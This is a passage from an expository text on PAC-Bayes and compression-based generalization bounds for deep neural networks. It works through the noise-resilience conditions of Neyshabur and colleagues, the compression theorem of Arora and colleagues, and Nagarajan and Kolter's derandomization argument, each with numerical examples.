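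Activation patterns can also be stable in a different sense. *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties* (2026) calls a network's weights pattern-stable if the set of all patterns that occur, over all possible inputs, stays the same when the weights change slightly. A first-layer unit whose weights are all zero breaks this stability, because it is off for every input and an arbitrarily small change can turn it on for some. Even if the set stays the same, a particular input can move from one pattern to another. Pattern stability also holds only for small enough changes, which may not include noise of a given σ.

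### Allowing a few flips

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur and colleagues allow some units to flip and state three conditions under which noise still changes the output only slightly. The conditions use the Frobenius norm of a matrix, ‖W‖_F, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

Condition C1 excludes weak interaction between layers. Take any run of consecutive layers and let M be the product of their matrices A_i W_i, with the input vector allowed as the lowest factor. Split the run after a layer c with h_c units, so that M = M_upper M_lower. C1 requires

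‖M‖_F ≥ (μ/√h_c) ‖M_upper‖_F ‖M_lower‖_F

for every such run and split, with one positive constant μ. For independent random matrices the two sides are about equal at μ = 1. C1 fails if the lower layers send their signal in directions that the upper layers ignore. Suppose that the lower part writes only to the second coordinate and the upper part reads only the first. The output is zero, but noise in the lower part also reaches the first coordinate and passes through. Noise is then large compared with the signal, even though both parts may have ordinary norms.

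C1 requires strong interaction because it limits the noise relative to the size of the output, even though spectral norms were a problem because they assume too much interaction. A bound on the Jacobians, which Nagarajan and Kolter use, limits the absolute size of the noise instead.

Condition C2 limits how many units have pre-activations near zero. For every t > 0, the share of units in a layer with a pre-activation between −t and t must be at most C2·t, where C2 is a constant with the same name as the condition. The paper prints the condition without absolute values, but the proof uses them. With C2 = 5, at most 5% of units have pre-activations within 0.01 of zero. The constant depends on the scale of the pre-activations, so the layer of 1,000 units described above, with pre-activations of around 0.03, would need a C2 of about 25.

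Condition C3 rules out units with unusually large incoming weights. In a layer with h units, the longest row of the weight matrix may have length at most C3‖A_i W_i‖_F/√h, which is C3 times the root-mean-square row length when the rows of inactive units count as zero. If half the units are on and all rows are equally long, C3 must be at least √2. This matters because a unit with large incoming weights magnifies any change in the layer below. If such a unit is off, freezing the activation pattern removes its effect entirely, but if noise turns it on, it can change the output a great deal. Proofs about compressed networks use another condition, interlayer smoothness, to handle units that switch on or off.

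### The theorem and its two errors

Neyshabur and colleagues split the change in the output into two parts. The frozen-pattern error is the change the noise would cause if every unit kept its state. The flip error is the difference between the noisy network's output with its new activation pattern and its output with the old one. By the triangle inequality, the total change is at most the sum of the two.

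To bound the frozen-pattern error, they expand the product (W_D + U_D) A_{D−1} (W_{D−1} + U_{D−1}) … A_1 (W_1 + U_1) x. Apart from the original output, this gives 2^D − 1 terms, in each of which noise matrices replace the weights of one or more layers. If only layer i is replaced, the average size of the term is at most σ_i times the Frobenius norms of the parts above and below, where σ_i is the standard deviation of the noise in that layer. Applying C1 on both sides of layer i turns this into at most r_i‖f(x)‖, with

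r_i = σ_i √(h_i h_{i−1}) / (μ² ‖W_i‖_F).

The quantity σ_i√(h_i h_{i−1}) is the typical Frobenius norm of the noise matrix. So r_i is the size of the noise relative to the weights, divided by μ². A term with several noisy layers is at most the product of their r_i times ‖f(x)‖. Summing over all combinations of layers gives

frozen-pattern error ≤ [(1 + r_1)(1 + r_2) … (1 + r_D) − 1] ‖f(x)‖.

The proof bounds the flip error using a threshold like the one derived above. With high probability, the noise at any unit of the first layer is at most C_δσ_1, where C_δ = 2√(ln(Dh/δ)), h is the width of the widest layer and the input has norm 1. Only units closer to zero than this can flip, and by C2 there are at most C2·h_1·C_δ·σ_1 of them. With C2 = 5, σ_1 = 0.001, 1,000 units in each of ten layers and δ = 0.01, that is at most 37 units. Each also has a small pre-activation, so halving σ reduces both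 the number of possible flips and the size of each. The flip error in the first layer is at most proportional to σ^(3/2), so it shrinks faster than σ as σ goes to zero. Changes in lower layers also affect higher layers, and C3 limits this effect. The proof drops some higher-order terms there, on the assumption that the noise is small.

The theorem combines both errors with the PAC-Bayes inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ,

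average test loss of the noisy copies ≤ training loss of w + O(C_L F (E_frozen + E_flip)) + √((Σ ‖W_i‖_F²/σ_i² + ln(2m/δ))/m).

Here F is the average norm of the network's outputs on the training inputs, and E_frozen is the bracket above. E_flip is the product of all the factors (1 + C2·C3·r_i), multiplied by the product of all the factors (1 + C_δ·C2·r_i) minus 1. The constant C_L limits how fast the loss can change with the outputs. The theorem therefore requires a continuous loss and does not apply directly to the error rate, which jumps when the predicted class changes.

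The products in E_frozen and E_flip grow exponentially with depth if the noise in each layer stays the same. Neyshabur and colleagues avoid this by making r_i proportional to 1/D, because a product of D factors of the form 1 + c/D never exceeds e^c, however deep the network is. The smaller noise raises the last term by a factor of D, so the bound grows only linearly with depth, apart from the effect of the larger number of weights in a deeper network. The product bound, by contrast, doubles with every layer if the spectral norms are 2.

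### What the check found

Neyshabur and colleagues tested the conditions on a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units each, trained on MNIST. They found μ ≥ 1/4, C2 ≤ 5 and C3 ≤ 3. These constants are moderate even though the network has more than 10 million weights, but the test covered only one architecture and one easy dataset.

They also compared the trained network with its own random initialisation and found the two very similar on all three conditions. The conditions therefore seem to come largely from the random starting weights and to survive training, which makes them more likely to hold for other wide networks. But they provide little information about what the network has learned, since an untrained network meets them about as well and classifies no better than chance. Any difference in the bound between a network that generalises and one that does not must come mostly from other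 terms, such as the training loss or the norms of the weights.

The measured constants do not give a useful bound either. Suppose the Frobenius norm of the noise in every layer is a fraction ρ of that of the weights. The sum in the last term of the theorem then equals p/ρ², where p is the number of weights, and the last term is at least √(p/m)/ρ. For 10 million weights and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, that is about 13/ρ, which is far above 1 even if the noise is as large as the weights. Keeping E_flip at 0.1 with the constants at their measured limits requires ρ to be about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵, which makes the last term about 800,000. The theorem removes the exponential dependence on depth but, like the classical bounds, depends on the number of weights. Centring the prior on the initial weights would help here too.

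This bound would apply only to the stochastic network, even if it were small. Nagarajan and Kolter point out that this would still be true if there were no flips on the training inputs.

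## How does noise resilience let a network be compressed, and what does that prove?

If a network tolerates large random errors in its weights, much of the detail in those weights is unnecessary, and a network with a far shorter description may produce nearly the same outputs. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) used this idea to derive a bound in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*. They replace the trained network with a compressed one and bound the test error of the replacement by counting its parameters.

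### Counting the replacement's parameters

Suppose the replacement has q parameters, each of which can take r values. There are then r^q possible replacements. For any one of them, the chance that its test error exceeds its training error by more than τ is at most exp(−2τ²m), by Hoeffding's inequality. The chance that this happens for at least one is at most r^q times as large. Setting that to δ shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every possible replacement g satisfies

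test error of g ≤ training error of g + √((q ln r + ln(1/δ))/(2m)).

Now suppose that on every training input each score of g is within γ of the original network's score. As in the earlier margin argument, g is then right wherever the original has a margin above 2γ. (Arora and colleagues write γ for both quantities, which only affects constants.) The training error of g is therefore at most the original's margin loss, and

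test error of g ≤ margin loss of the original + O(√(q log r/m)).

With 50,000 training examples, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 parameters of 256 possible values each, the added term is 0.24. It reaches 1 at about 18,000 such parameters.

This is close to a PAC-Bayes bound. If the prior gives every possible replacement the same probability and Q puts all its weight on g, the KL divergence is exactly q ln r. The replacement may also use a "helper string", which is any information fixed before the training data arrive, without increasing the bound. The helper string can be the random initial weights, so that only the change made by training has to be compressed.

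### Compression by random projection

To compress an h × h weight matrix W, Arora and colleagues draw k random matrices M_1, …, M_k with entries of +1 or −1 and put them in the helper string. They store only the k numbers s_i = ⟨W, M_i⟩, where ⟨W, M_i⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The rebuilt matrix is

Ŵ = (s_1 M_1 + … + s_k M_k)/k.

Each s_i M_i equals W on average. In any one entry, the matching entry of W is multiplied by (±1)² = 1, while the other entries of W appear with random signs and average to zero. The error in each entry is a sum of many small random terms. Like Gaussian noise, the error has no preferred direction. For any two vectors u and v chosen independently of the M_i, the error in u·Wv has a standard deviation of about ‖W‖_F‖u‖‖v‖/√k. Adding independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = ‖W‖_F/√k to every weight would have about the same effect.

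Storing 10,000 numbers in place of a 1,000 × 1,000 weight matrix W gives an error matrix whose Frobenius norm is ten times that of W. This error acts as noise, so the compressed network can work only if its layers pass on the signal much better than they pass on noise.

Arora and colleagues also try a simpler method, which drops the small singular values of each matrix. It gives a short proof of the spectral-norm bound by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro, but it makes the same worst-case assumption about later layers. The random projection avoids that assumption.

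### Noise sensitivity

The quantity that separates signal from noise is the noise sensitivity of a map M at an input x. Let η be a vector of independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1, and add ‖x‖η to the input. The noise sensitivity is the average of

‖M(x + ‖x‖η) − M(x)‖² / ‖M(x)‖².

For a matrix, the numerator is ‖x‖²‖Mη‖². Each coordinate of Mη is Gaussian, with a variance equal to the squared length of the corresponding row of M. Adding up the rows shows that ‖Mη‖² averages ‖M‖_F², so the noise sensitivity is

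‖M‖_F²‖x‖²/‖Mx‖².

The noise sensitivity of M at x is smallest when x points in the direction that M stretches most. It then equals the stable rank of M, which is ‖M‖_F² divided by the squared spectral norm.

A random 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that roughly preserves the length of x, like those in the previous section, has a squared Frobenius norm of about 1,000, so its noise sensitivity is about 1,000. A rank-one matrix has a noise sensitivity of 1 if x is parallel to the matrix's rows. In both cases, the squared length of the noise vector is about 1,000 times that of x before the matrix is applied. The random matrix leaves this ratio roughly unchanged, while the rank-one matrix reduces it to 1.

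### The four properties

Arora and colleagues state four properties that must each hold for every training input. As before, f^d(x) is the output of layer d, g^d(x) is that layer's vector of pre-activations, and J is the Jacobian from layer d to a later layer e.

The layer cushion μ_d is the largest number for which

μ_d ‖W_d‖_F ‖f^{d−1}(x)‖ ≤ ‖g^d(x)‖.

The cushion μ_d lies between 0 and 1, and 1/μ_d² is the highest noise sensitivity of W_d at any training input. A large cushion means the layer's weights are well aligned with the signals they receive.

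The interlayer cushion μ_{d,e} extends this to several layers. It is the largest number for which μ_{d,e}‖J‖_F‖g^d(x)‖ ≤ ‖Jg^d(x)‖. The symbol μ_{d→} denotes the smallest interlayer cushion from layer d to any layer e ≥ d. This includes e = d, where J is the identity matrix, with Frobenius norm √h, so μ_{d→} is at most 1/√h.

The activation contraction c is the smallest number for which ‖g^d(x)‖ ≤ c‖f^d(x)‖ in every layer. It bounds how much ReLU can shrink the signal's norm. If half the units are on and all the pre-activations have about the same magnitude, c is about √2.

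These three are enough if the activation pattern stays frozen. The fourth, interlayer smoothness, deals with flips. Let η now be the error that compressing earlier layers causes at layer d. The smoothness ρ is the largest number (the paper prints "smallest") such that, with high probability over the compression, the true output of layer e differs from the frozen-pattern prediction J(g^d(x) + η) by at most

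(1/ρ) × (‖η‖/‖g^d(x)‖) × ‖g^e(x)‖.

If the noise at layer d is 10% of the signal and ρ is 50, flips change layer e by at most 0.2% of its size. Neyshabur and colleagues derived a limit on the flip error from conditions C1 to C3. Interlayer smoothness is instead an assumption that the error is limited, which the experiments test.

### The theorem

The proof compresses one layer at a time and follows the error upwards. Suppose the projection of W_d has relative accuracy ε_d, meaning that its error in u·W_d v is at most ε_d‖W_d‖_F‖u‖‖v‖. With the pattern frozen, the error at layer e is at most ε_d‖J‖_F‖W_d‖_F‖f^{d−1}‖. The layer cushion turns this into ε_d‖J‖_F‖g^d‖/μ_d, and the interlayer cushion turns that into

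ε_d‖g^e‖/(μ_d μ_{d→}).

The layers below have already been compressed, so the input to layer d is slightly wrong, and accounting for this error introduces a factor of 2c.

To keep the total relative error at the output below ε, the proof allows each of the D layers an error of ε/D and splits it into three equal parts. One covers the frozen-pattern error. The other two cover flips, since the proof applies smoothness once to the signal before compressing W_d and once after. This is why the theorem requires ρ ≥ 3D. The required accuracy ε_d is then proportional to ε μ_d μ_{d→}/(cD), and the projection needs about 1/ε_d² stored numbers, apart from a logarithm. Choosing ε as γ/‖f(x)‖, up to a constant, for the training input with the largest output keeps the scores close enough. With high probability over the training set and the compression, it follows that

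test error of the compressed network ≤ margin loss of the original + Õ(√(c²D² max‖f(x)‖² S/(γ²m))),

where S is the sum of 1/(μ_d² μ_{d→}²) over the layers and Õ hides constants and logarithms.

The spectral norms no longer appear. Each layer contributes at least h to the sum S, because μ_{d→} is at most 1/√h. A layer of random weights also has a cushion of about 1/√h, so it contributes at least h², which is the number of weights in the layer. The theorem therefore does not guarantee any compression for an untrained network, and any compression has to come from training that aligns the weights with the signal.

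Weight sharing complicates the argument for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. Compressing the filter once gives every position the same error, so the errors no longer behave like independent noise. Compressing it separately at each position would require storing too many numbers. Arora and colleagues compromise by making the errors at any p positions independent, where p grows only logarithmically. This adds some factors to S.

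### What the experiments found

They tested the properties on VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs to 100% training accuracy and 92.45% validation accuracy. They added Gaussian noise to a layer's input, with a norm 10% that of the input, and found that the relative error fell rapidly through the later layers.

Training greatly increased the layer cushion relative to random initialisation, especially from layer 8 upwards, where most of the weights are. It preserved the other three properties but did not improve them much. The interlayer cushion was at its maximum of 1/√h in every layer but the first. So the layer cushion reflects something the network has learned, unlike C1 to C3, which looked alike before and after training.

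The smoothness requirement is harder to judge. Arora and colleagues describe the measured 1/ρ as a small constant, but the theorem applies to a 19-layer network only if 1/ρ is at most 1/57. They say the requirement could be dropped under the stronger assumption that the flip error shrinks faster than the noise.

They also trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, once on the true CIFAR-10 labels and once on shuffled ones. Both versions fitted the training set perfectly, but validation accuracy was 77.22% with true labels and 9.86% with shuffled ones. The network trained on true labels had larger layer cushions and a smaller activation contraction, both of which favour the network that generalises, though this compares only two networks. When they trained VGG-19, the training error nearly reached zero at about 120 epochs. The bound and the test error both kept improving after that,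 though the bound improved less. They rescaled the bound to fit on the same graph as the error, so only the trends can be compared.

The table gives the effective number of parameters that the theorem assigns to seven of the layers, ignoring the depth, the logarithms and the factor max‖f(x)‖²/γ².

| Layer | Effective parameters | Actual parameters | Effective as share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|
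| 1 | 1,645 | 1,728 | 95% |
| 4 | 644,654 | 147,456 | 437% |
| 6 | 3,457,882 | 589,824 | 586% |
| 9 | 36,921 | 1,179,648 | 3.1% |
| 12 | 22,735 | 2,359,296 | 1.0% |
| 15 | 26,584 | 2,359,296 | 1.1% |
| 18 | 5,052 | 262,144 | 1.9% |

The higher layers compress to between 1% and 3% of their size. But layers 4 and 6 would need more parameters after compression than before, and they account for 98% of the compressed total of about 4.2 million. With 50,000 training images, √(q/m) is about 9 and the bound is vacuous. Leaving layers 4 and 6 uncompressed would reduce the total to about 830,000 and √(q/m) to about 4. The bound would still be vacuous, and the omitted factor D² alone would multiply √(q/m) by 19.

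This bound is still a large improvement on the earlier ones. By the same rough accounting, the best earlier bound gave about 10¹⁵ effective parameters for this network, far more than the number of weights it has.

### From the compressed network back to the original

The theorem bounds the test error of the compressed network but not the original. Arora and colleagues point this out and note that PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem, because they apply to noisy copies of a network rather than the network itself.

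The cushions and the smoothness are known only on the training set. At an unseen input, the signal might be poorly aligned with the weights, and the compressed network could then give a different answer from the original. The random projection does not cause this problem, because its matrices do not depend on the data and its error behaves like Gaussian noise on new and training inputs alike. Arora and colleagues suggest proving that a network with these properties on the training data has them on the entire domain, but leave this to future work. Nagarajan and Kolter later proved a similar result for their own conditions, but for most inputs rather than all.

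Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression based bound for non-compressed network*, bound the original network's generalisation gap differently. They split it into the compressed network's gap plus the difference between the two networks' gaps. The first part is small because the compressed network comes from a small class. For the second, they show that two networks with similar outputs on the training set also have similar outputs on average over the whole distribution, so they need to consider only pairs of networks that are close in this sense. The differences within such pairs can fit random signs much less well than the full class of networks can, as measured by local Rademacher complexity.

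The argument assumes that training always returns a network from a class fixed in advance. In the main example, the weight matrices are nearly low-rank, meaning that the jth largest singular value is at most V_0 j^(−α), for some constants V_0 and α > 1/2. This is a property of the weights, so it needs no separate proof for new inputs. The resulting bound depends on the number of units instead of weights. Ten layers of width 1,000 have 10,000 units and about 10 million weights.

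The bound contains an unspecified constant, so nobody can compute its value. Even if that constant and the factors involving norms were all 1, the leading term would be about 4.3 for such a network with 60,000 examples. Suzuki and colleagues therefore explain how compressibility can help the original network, but they do not certify any particular network.

### Compression bounds that are not vacuous

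Later researchers obtained much smaller bounds by compressing a network with whatever method works and counting the bits in the result, instead of predicting compressibility from noise properties. If the compressed description has L bits, L ln 2 replaces q ln r in the bound. Noise resilience still matters because storing weights at low precision introduces rounding errors that the network has to tolerate.

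*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) credits Zhou and colleagues with the first such bound at the scale of ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million training photographs. It also warns that these bounds may not hold for the original, uncompressed network. *Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile. In its experiments on CIFAR-10, the KL term of a compression bound stayed flat as the training set grew, so any tightening from more data comes from dividing by a larger m, not from a change in the network's measured complexity.

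Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) do bound the unmodified network's test error in *Bound to Disagree*. It is at most the test error of a compressed surrogate plus the probability that the network and the surrogate predict different labels. Estimating that probability requires fresh inputs but no labels. They first trained the surrogate's weights on part of the data, so those weights could serve as a helper string for a bound on the rest of the data. The rest of the surrogate's description took about 40 bytes on MNIST and 30 on CIFAR-10.

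| Dataset | Surrogate: test error | Surrogate: bound | Original: test error | Original: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.89% | 2.45% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.95% | 20.15% | 5.84% | 35.06% |

These are useful certificates, but using fresh inputs breaks the rule that an explanation may use only the training set. Bazinet and colleagues obtained the same paper's tightest bounds, 1.79% and 17.36%, by training the surrogate on a random subset of the data and testing it on the rest, not by compressing weights.

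Language models are harder to bound because the words in a document are not independent examples. Early bounds treated whole documents as the examples, and according to Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, they needed compression by a factor of more than 100, which severely degraded the models. Finzi and colleagues instead bound the average loss per token (a word or part of a word), given the contexts in the training text. They evaluated the bound on Pythia models with weights rounded to 4 bits. In a typical case they describe, with 3 bits per weight and 20 training tokens per weight, the generalisation gap is at most about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss based on natural logarithms). The training loss is around 2 nats, and guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 11, so the bound is far from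 vacuous. But it applies to the rounded model with its predictions mixed slightly with uniform guessing, and it does not directly cover new contexts.

*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the tightest bounds for language models with billions of weights. Its method encodes how to train a model instead of encoding the weights. A student model generates candidate training texts from a shared random seed, a teacher trained on real data selects among them, and the code records only the selections. The selections take few bits when the student and teacher make similar predictions, so the length of the code does not depend directly on the number of weights. The resulting bounds are tighter than those from 4-bit rounding, even if rounding is assumed to lose no accuracy, and they tighten as models grow. However, they apply to the student, not to the teacher trained on real data.

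## How can conditions checked on training inputs be carried to unseen inputs?

Nagarajan and Kolter prove a bound for the trained network itself, with no noise in its weights and no compression. Their main idea is to treat each condition for noise resilience as something the network satisfies or fails at each input, just as it classifies each input correctly or incorrectly. The loss in the PAC-Bayes inequality can count the inputs at which a hidden layer's output is too large, instead of misclassified examples. A condition that holds on the training inputs can therefore generalise in the same sense as a low training error does.

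The proof risks being circular, because transferring a condition from the noisy copies to the trained network requires noise resilience on unseen inputs, which the conditions were supposed to establish. Nagarajan and Kolter avoid this by proving the conditions in a fixed order. The resilience needed to transfer the first condition doesn't depend on any conditions, and the resilience needed for each later one depends only on the conditions before it. The argument applies to any classifier with numerical weights, so a small linear network is enough to show every step.

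### Properties and thresholds

An input-dependent property is a number ρ(w, x, y) calculated from the weights w, an input x and its label y. The margin is one such property. Most of the others, such as the norm of a hidden layer's output, do not depend on the label. Each property has a positive threshold Δ, and larger values of ρ are better.

An upper limit must be rewritten as a lower limit to fit this form. Suppose the output f(x) of a hidden layer should have a norm below 10. Let ρ = 20 − ‖f(x)‖ and Δ = 10. Then ρ > Δ means that the norm is below 10, and ρ > 0 means that it is below 20.

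The proof assumes ρ > Δ on the training inputs and derives only ρ > 0 on most unseen inputs. Half of the gap Δ allows for noise in the step from the trained network to its noisy copies on unseen inputs, and the other half allows for noise in the step back on the training inputs. Margin bounds already use such a gap, since they compare the share of training margins below γ with the share of unseen margins below 0.

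For the linear example, take a network with two classes, 100 hidden units and no ReLU function. It computes the hidden output a = W_1 x and then the score w_2·a, which gives the class and the margin as in the earlier linear classifier. Three conditions are enough here:

| Property ρ | Threshold Δ | Condition on training inputs | Weaker form for unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 − ‖x‖ | 1 | input norm below 1 | input norm below 2 |
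| 2 − ‖a‖ | 1 | hidden norm below 1 | hidden norm below 2 |
| margin | 0.5 | margin above 0.5 | margin above 0 |

The network must satisfy the first two conditions on every training input. It may fail the third on some training inputs, which then count towards the margin loss. We also assume that ‖w_2‖ is at most 1. This assumption also holds on unseen inputs because it concerns only the weights, which are the same for every input.

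### The ordering rule

Nagarajan and Kolter group the properties into R sets and put the margin last, as set R + 1. One set can contain many properties, such as all the pre-activations of a layer. The ordering rule concerns any example at which every property in sets 1 to r − 1 is positive. It requires that the noise, drawn with standard deviation σ, has a probability of at most 1/((R + 1)√m) of doing both of the following:

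- changing some property in set r by more than half its threshold, and
- changing every property in sets 1 to r − 1 by at most half its threshold.

Under this rule, if the earlier conditions hold at an input, noise rarely disturbs set r without first disturbing an earlier set. A larger σ makes the rule harder to satisfy, and the bound uses the largest σ that satisfies it.

The published paper has a misprint here. It states the condition as noise rarely disturbing *all* the properties in set r, but the proof requires that noise rarely disturb *any* of them. Nagarajan gives the correct version in his thesis. Under the misprinted condition, noise could disturb 999 of a layer's 1,000 pre-activations in every draw, as long as the remaining one stayed nearly unchanged.

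The rule is that if the earlier properties are positive at an input, then noise has little effect there. Nagarajan and Kolter prove this for every possible input, including unseen ones, from the architecture alone and without any data. The proof doesn't assume that the earlier properties are positive at unseen inputs, which is the kind of assumption they want to avoid, so this has to be established from the data.

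In the linear example, R is 2. With 60,000 training examples, the rule allows each set to be the first one disturbed in at most 0.14% of draws. When σ is 0.02, the three sets behave as follows.

Noise in the weights does not change the input or its norm. It changes the hidden output by U_1 x, where U_1 is the noise in W_1. The entries of U_1 x are 100 independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ‖x‖. If the input norm is below 2, U_1 x has a typical length of at most 0.4, and its length exceeds 0.5 in at most 0.03% of draws.

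The score changes by w_2·U_1 x + u_2·(a + U_1 x), where u_2 is the noise in w_2. Suppose the input and hidden norms are both below 2 and the noise has changed the hidden output by at most 0.5. The two parts of the change then have standard deviations of at most 0.04 and 0.05, which combine to 0.064. The margin changes by more than 0.25 in about 0.01% of noise draws.

The order matters because the last calculation would fail without the hidden-norm condition. If W_1 had a spectral norm of 10, an unseen input of norm 2 could produce a hidden output of norm 20. Noise would then change the score with a standard deviation of at least 0.4, and by more than 0.25 in over half of the draws. Nagarajan makes the same point about deep networks, where a guarantee for the fifth layer on test data first requires one for the second layer.

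### From the trained network to its copies and back

The central tool is a theorem that turns a PAC-Bayes bound on noisy copies into a bound on the trained network. Call the network resilient at an example if, in all but a fraction 1/√m of noise draws, no property changes by more than half its threshold. Let μ_train be the share of training examples at which the network is not resilient, and let μ_test be the probability that it is not resilient at a new example. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every weight vector w satisfies

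share of unseen examples with some ρ ≤ 0 ≤ share of training examples with some ρ ≤ Δ + μ_train + μ_test + 2√((2KL + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)) + 2/√m.

With the prior centred on the initial weights, KL is again the squared distance that training moved the weights, divided by 2σ².

The proof uses a family of losses L_c. For any network v and number c, L_c(v) is 1 at an example if at least one property of v is at most cΔ there, and 0 otherwise. The left-hand side of the theorem is the average of L_0(w) on unseen data, and the first term on the right is the average of L_1(w) on the training data. The proof connects these two averages through the copies, using L_½.

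Start with an unseen example at which w is resilient but has a property at or below 0. In all but a fraction 1/√m of draws, noise raises that property by at most Δ/2, so it is still at most Δ/2 in the copy. The copy's L_½ is then 1. The average of L_½ over the copies is therefore at least 1 − 1/√m at this example, which is within 1/√m of L_0(w). If w has no property at or below 0, L_0(w) is 0 and there is nothing to prove. Averaging over all unseen examples, and treating every example where w is not resilient as a failure, gives

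test L_0 of w ≤ average test L_½ of the copies + 1/√m + μ_test.

Next comes the PAC-Bayes inequality, applied to L_½:

average test L_½ of the copies ≤ average training L_½ of the copies + 2√((2KL + ln(2m/δ))/(m − 1)).

The last step returns to the trained network on the training set. Take a training example at which w is resilient, and a copy with some property at or below Δ/2. Unless the draw is one of the rare harmful ones, the same property of w is at most Δ, so L_1(w) is 1. Hence

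average training L_½ of the copies ≤ training L_1 of w + 1/√m + μ_train.

Chaining the three inequalities proves the theorem. In the first step, Nagarajan and Kolter instead divide by 1 − 1/√m, so the last term in Nagarajan's thesis is 2/(√m − 1). With 60,000 examples, both versions of the term are about 0.008.

If the margin is the only property, the left-hand side is the test error and the first term on the right is the margin loss. The theorem then has the form of an ordinary generalisation bound, except for μ_test, which depends on how the network responds to noise on unseen data and cannot be determined directly from the training set.

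### Judging the noise at each input separately

The theorem asks less of the noise than the all-input approach of Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro does, and the difference lies in the order of two quantifiers. Their requirement fixes the noise first and then looks for an input that it harms:

Pr over the noise [the change exceeds Δ/2 at some input x] ≤ 1/2.

Nagarajan and Kolter fix the input first and then draw the noise:

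for most inputs x, Pr over the noise [the change at x exceeds Δ/2] ≤ 1/√m.

The two requirements can give very different results. Suppose that there are 1,000 inputs and 1,000 equally likely noise draws, and that each draw harms exactly one input, a different one each time. The probability that a draw harms at least one input is then 1, so the all-input requirement fails completely. But each input is harmed in only 0.1% of draws, well below the 0.41% that the second requirement allows for 60,000 training examples.

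Gaussian noise on many weights behaves much like this, as it did in the linear classifier with 10,000 weights. Nagarajan and Kolter avoid the product of spectral norms by fixing the input first.

The weaker requirement is enough because the proof compares averages taken over both inputs and noise draws, and the order of averaging does not change the result. No single noise draw has to be harmless on every input.

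The new requirement is stricter in one respect, because it allows harm in a fraction 1/√m of draws instead of half. For a Gaussian change, σ only has to be about four times smaller, since half of all draws stay within 0.67 standard deviations of zero and all but 0.41% stay within 2.87. That factor grows only like √(ln m) and doesn't depend on the number of weights.

Nagarajan and Kolter describe their requirement as similar in spirit, though technically different, to those in David McAllester's 2003 work on PAC-Bayes margin bounds and in *Stability and Generalization in Structured Prediction* by London, Huang and Getoor (2016). Structured prediction means predicting many interdependent labels at once, such as the part of speech of every word in a document. London and colleagues use stability to convert a bound for a randomised predictor into one for a deterministic predictor, a step they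 call "derandomization". Their definition of stability covers functions that are stable only on part of their domain and random functions that are stable only with high probability. Nagarajan and Kolter add a way to establish the resilience on unseen data that such a conversion needs.

### Carrying the conditions over one at a time

Each condition has a full form, ρ > Δ, and a weak form, ρ > 0. Let p_r be the probability that a new example violates the weak form of at least one condition in sets 1 to r, so p_0 = 0. Assume that every training example satisfies the full form of every condition in sets 1 to R. The aim is to show that p_r is at most p_{r−1} + ε, with the same small ε at every step.

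The theorem can be applied to all the properties in sets 1 to r together. The first term of its bound, the share of training examples with some ρ ≤ Δ, is zero by assumption.

The two μ terms require a bound on how often noise disturbs any of these properties. Suppose sets 1 to r − 1 are all positive at an example. If noise disturbs anything in sets 1 to r, there is a first set that it disturbs. Under the ordering rule, each set has probability at most 1/((R + 1)√m) of being that first set. There are at most R + 1 sets, so the probability that noise disturbs any of them is at most 1/√m, and the network is therefore resilient at this example.

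Every training example satisfies the earlier conditions with room to spare, which makes μ_train zero. On unseen data, the network can fail to be resilient only where one of the earlier conditions fails, so μ_test is at most p_{r−1}. The theorem therefore gives

p_r ≤ p_{r−1} + ε, with ε = 2√((2KL + ln(2m(R + 1)/δ))/(m − 1)) + 2/√m.

The logarithm contains an extra factor of R + 1 because the proof applies the theorem R + 1 times, each time with a different loss, and has to divide δ among these applications.

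After R steps, p_R is at most Rε. The final step adds the margin. Here the training term need not be zero, because some training examples may have a margin of γ or less, and it equals the margin loss. A wrong answer on a new example means that its margin is not positive, apart from ties, so the test error is at most p_{R+1}, and

test error ≤ margin loss on the training set at γ + (R + 1)ε.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's general theorem, which they state without the constants, the added term is of order R√((2KL + ln(2mR/δ))/(m − 1)), up to logarithmic factors. For ReLU networks, R grows in proportion to the depth.

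The theorem assumes that the conditions hold on every training example and proves that weaker versions hold on most unseen inputs. Up to a fraction Rε of unseen inputs may violate even the weaker conditions, and the network may be highly sensitive to noise on those inputs. The proof counts them all as errors. The theorem also does not predict that training will produce a network that meets the conditions. They have to be checked on the training set afterwards, and if they fail there, the theorem offers no guarantee.

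For the linear example, suppose training has moved the weights a distance of 0.5 from their initial values. With σ = 0.02, the KL divergence is about 312. For 60,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is then about 0.215, and the three steps are as follows.

1. All training inputs have norm below 1, and noise cannot change this norm. At most 21.5% of unseen inputs therefore have norm 2 or more.
2. All training inputs produce a hidden norm below 1. Noise rarely disturbs the hidden norm at an input of norm below 2, so the exceptions are among the 21.5%. Adding another ε shows that at most 43% of unseen inputs violate either condition.
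3. At the remaining inputs, noise rarely disturbs the margin. If 1% of training examples have a margin of 0.5 or less, the test error is at most 0.01 + 0.645, or about 0.65.

This bound is below 1 but not useful, since random guessing between two equally common classes gives an error of 0.5. The first step is also looser than necessary, because the input norm does not depend on the weights and an ordinary confidence bound would therefore limit the share of exceptions to far less than 21.5%.

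### Removing the factor R

The bound grows with R because the induction applies the PAC-Bayes inequality at every step. The same assumptions allow a shorter proof that applies it only once.

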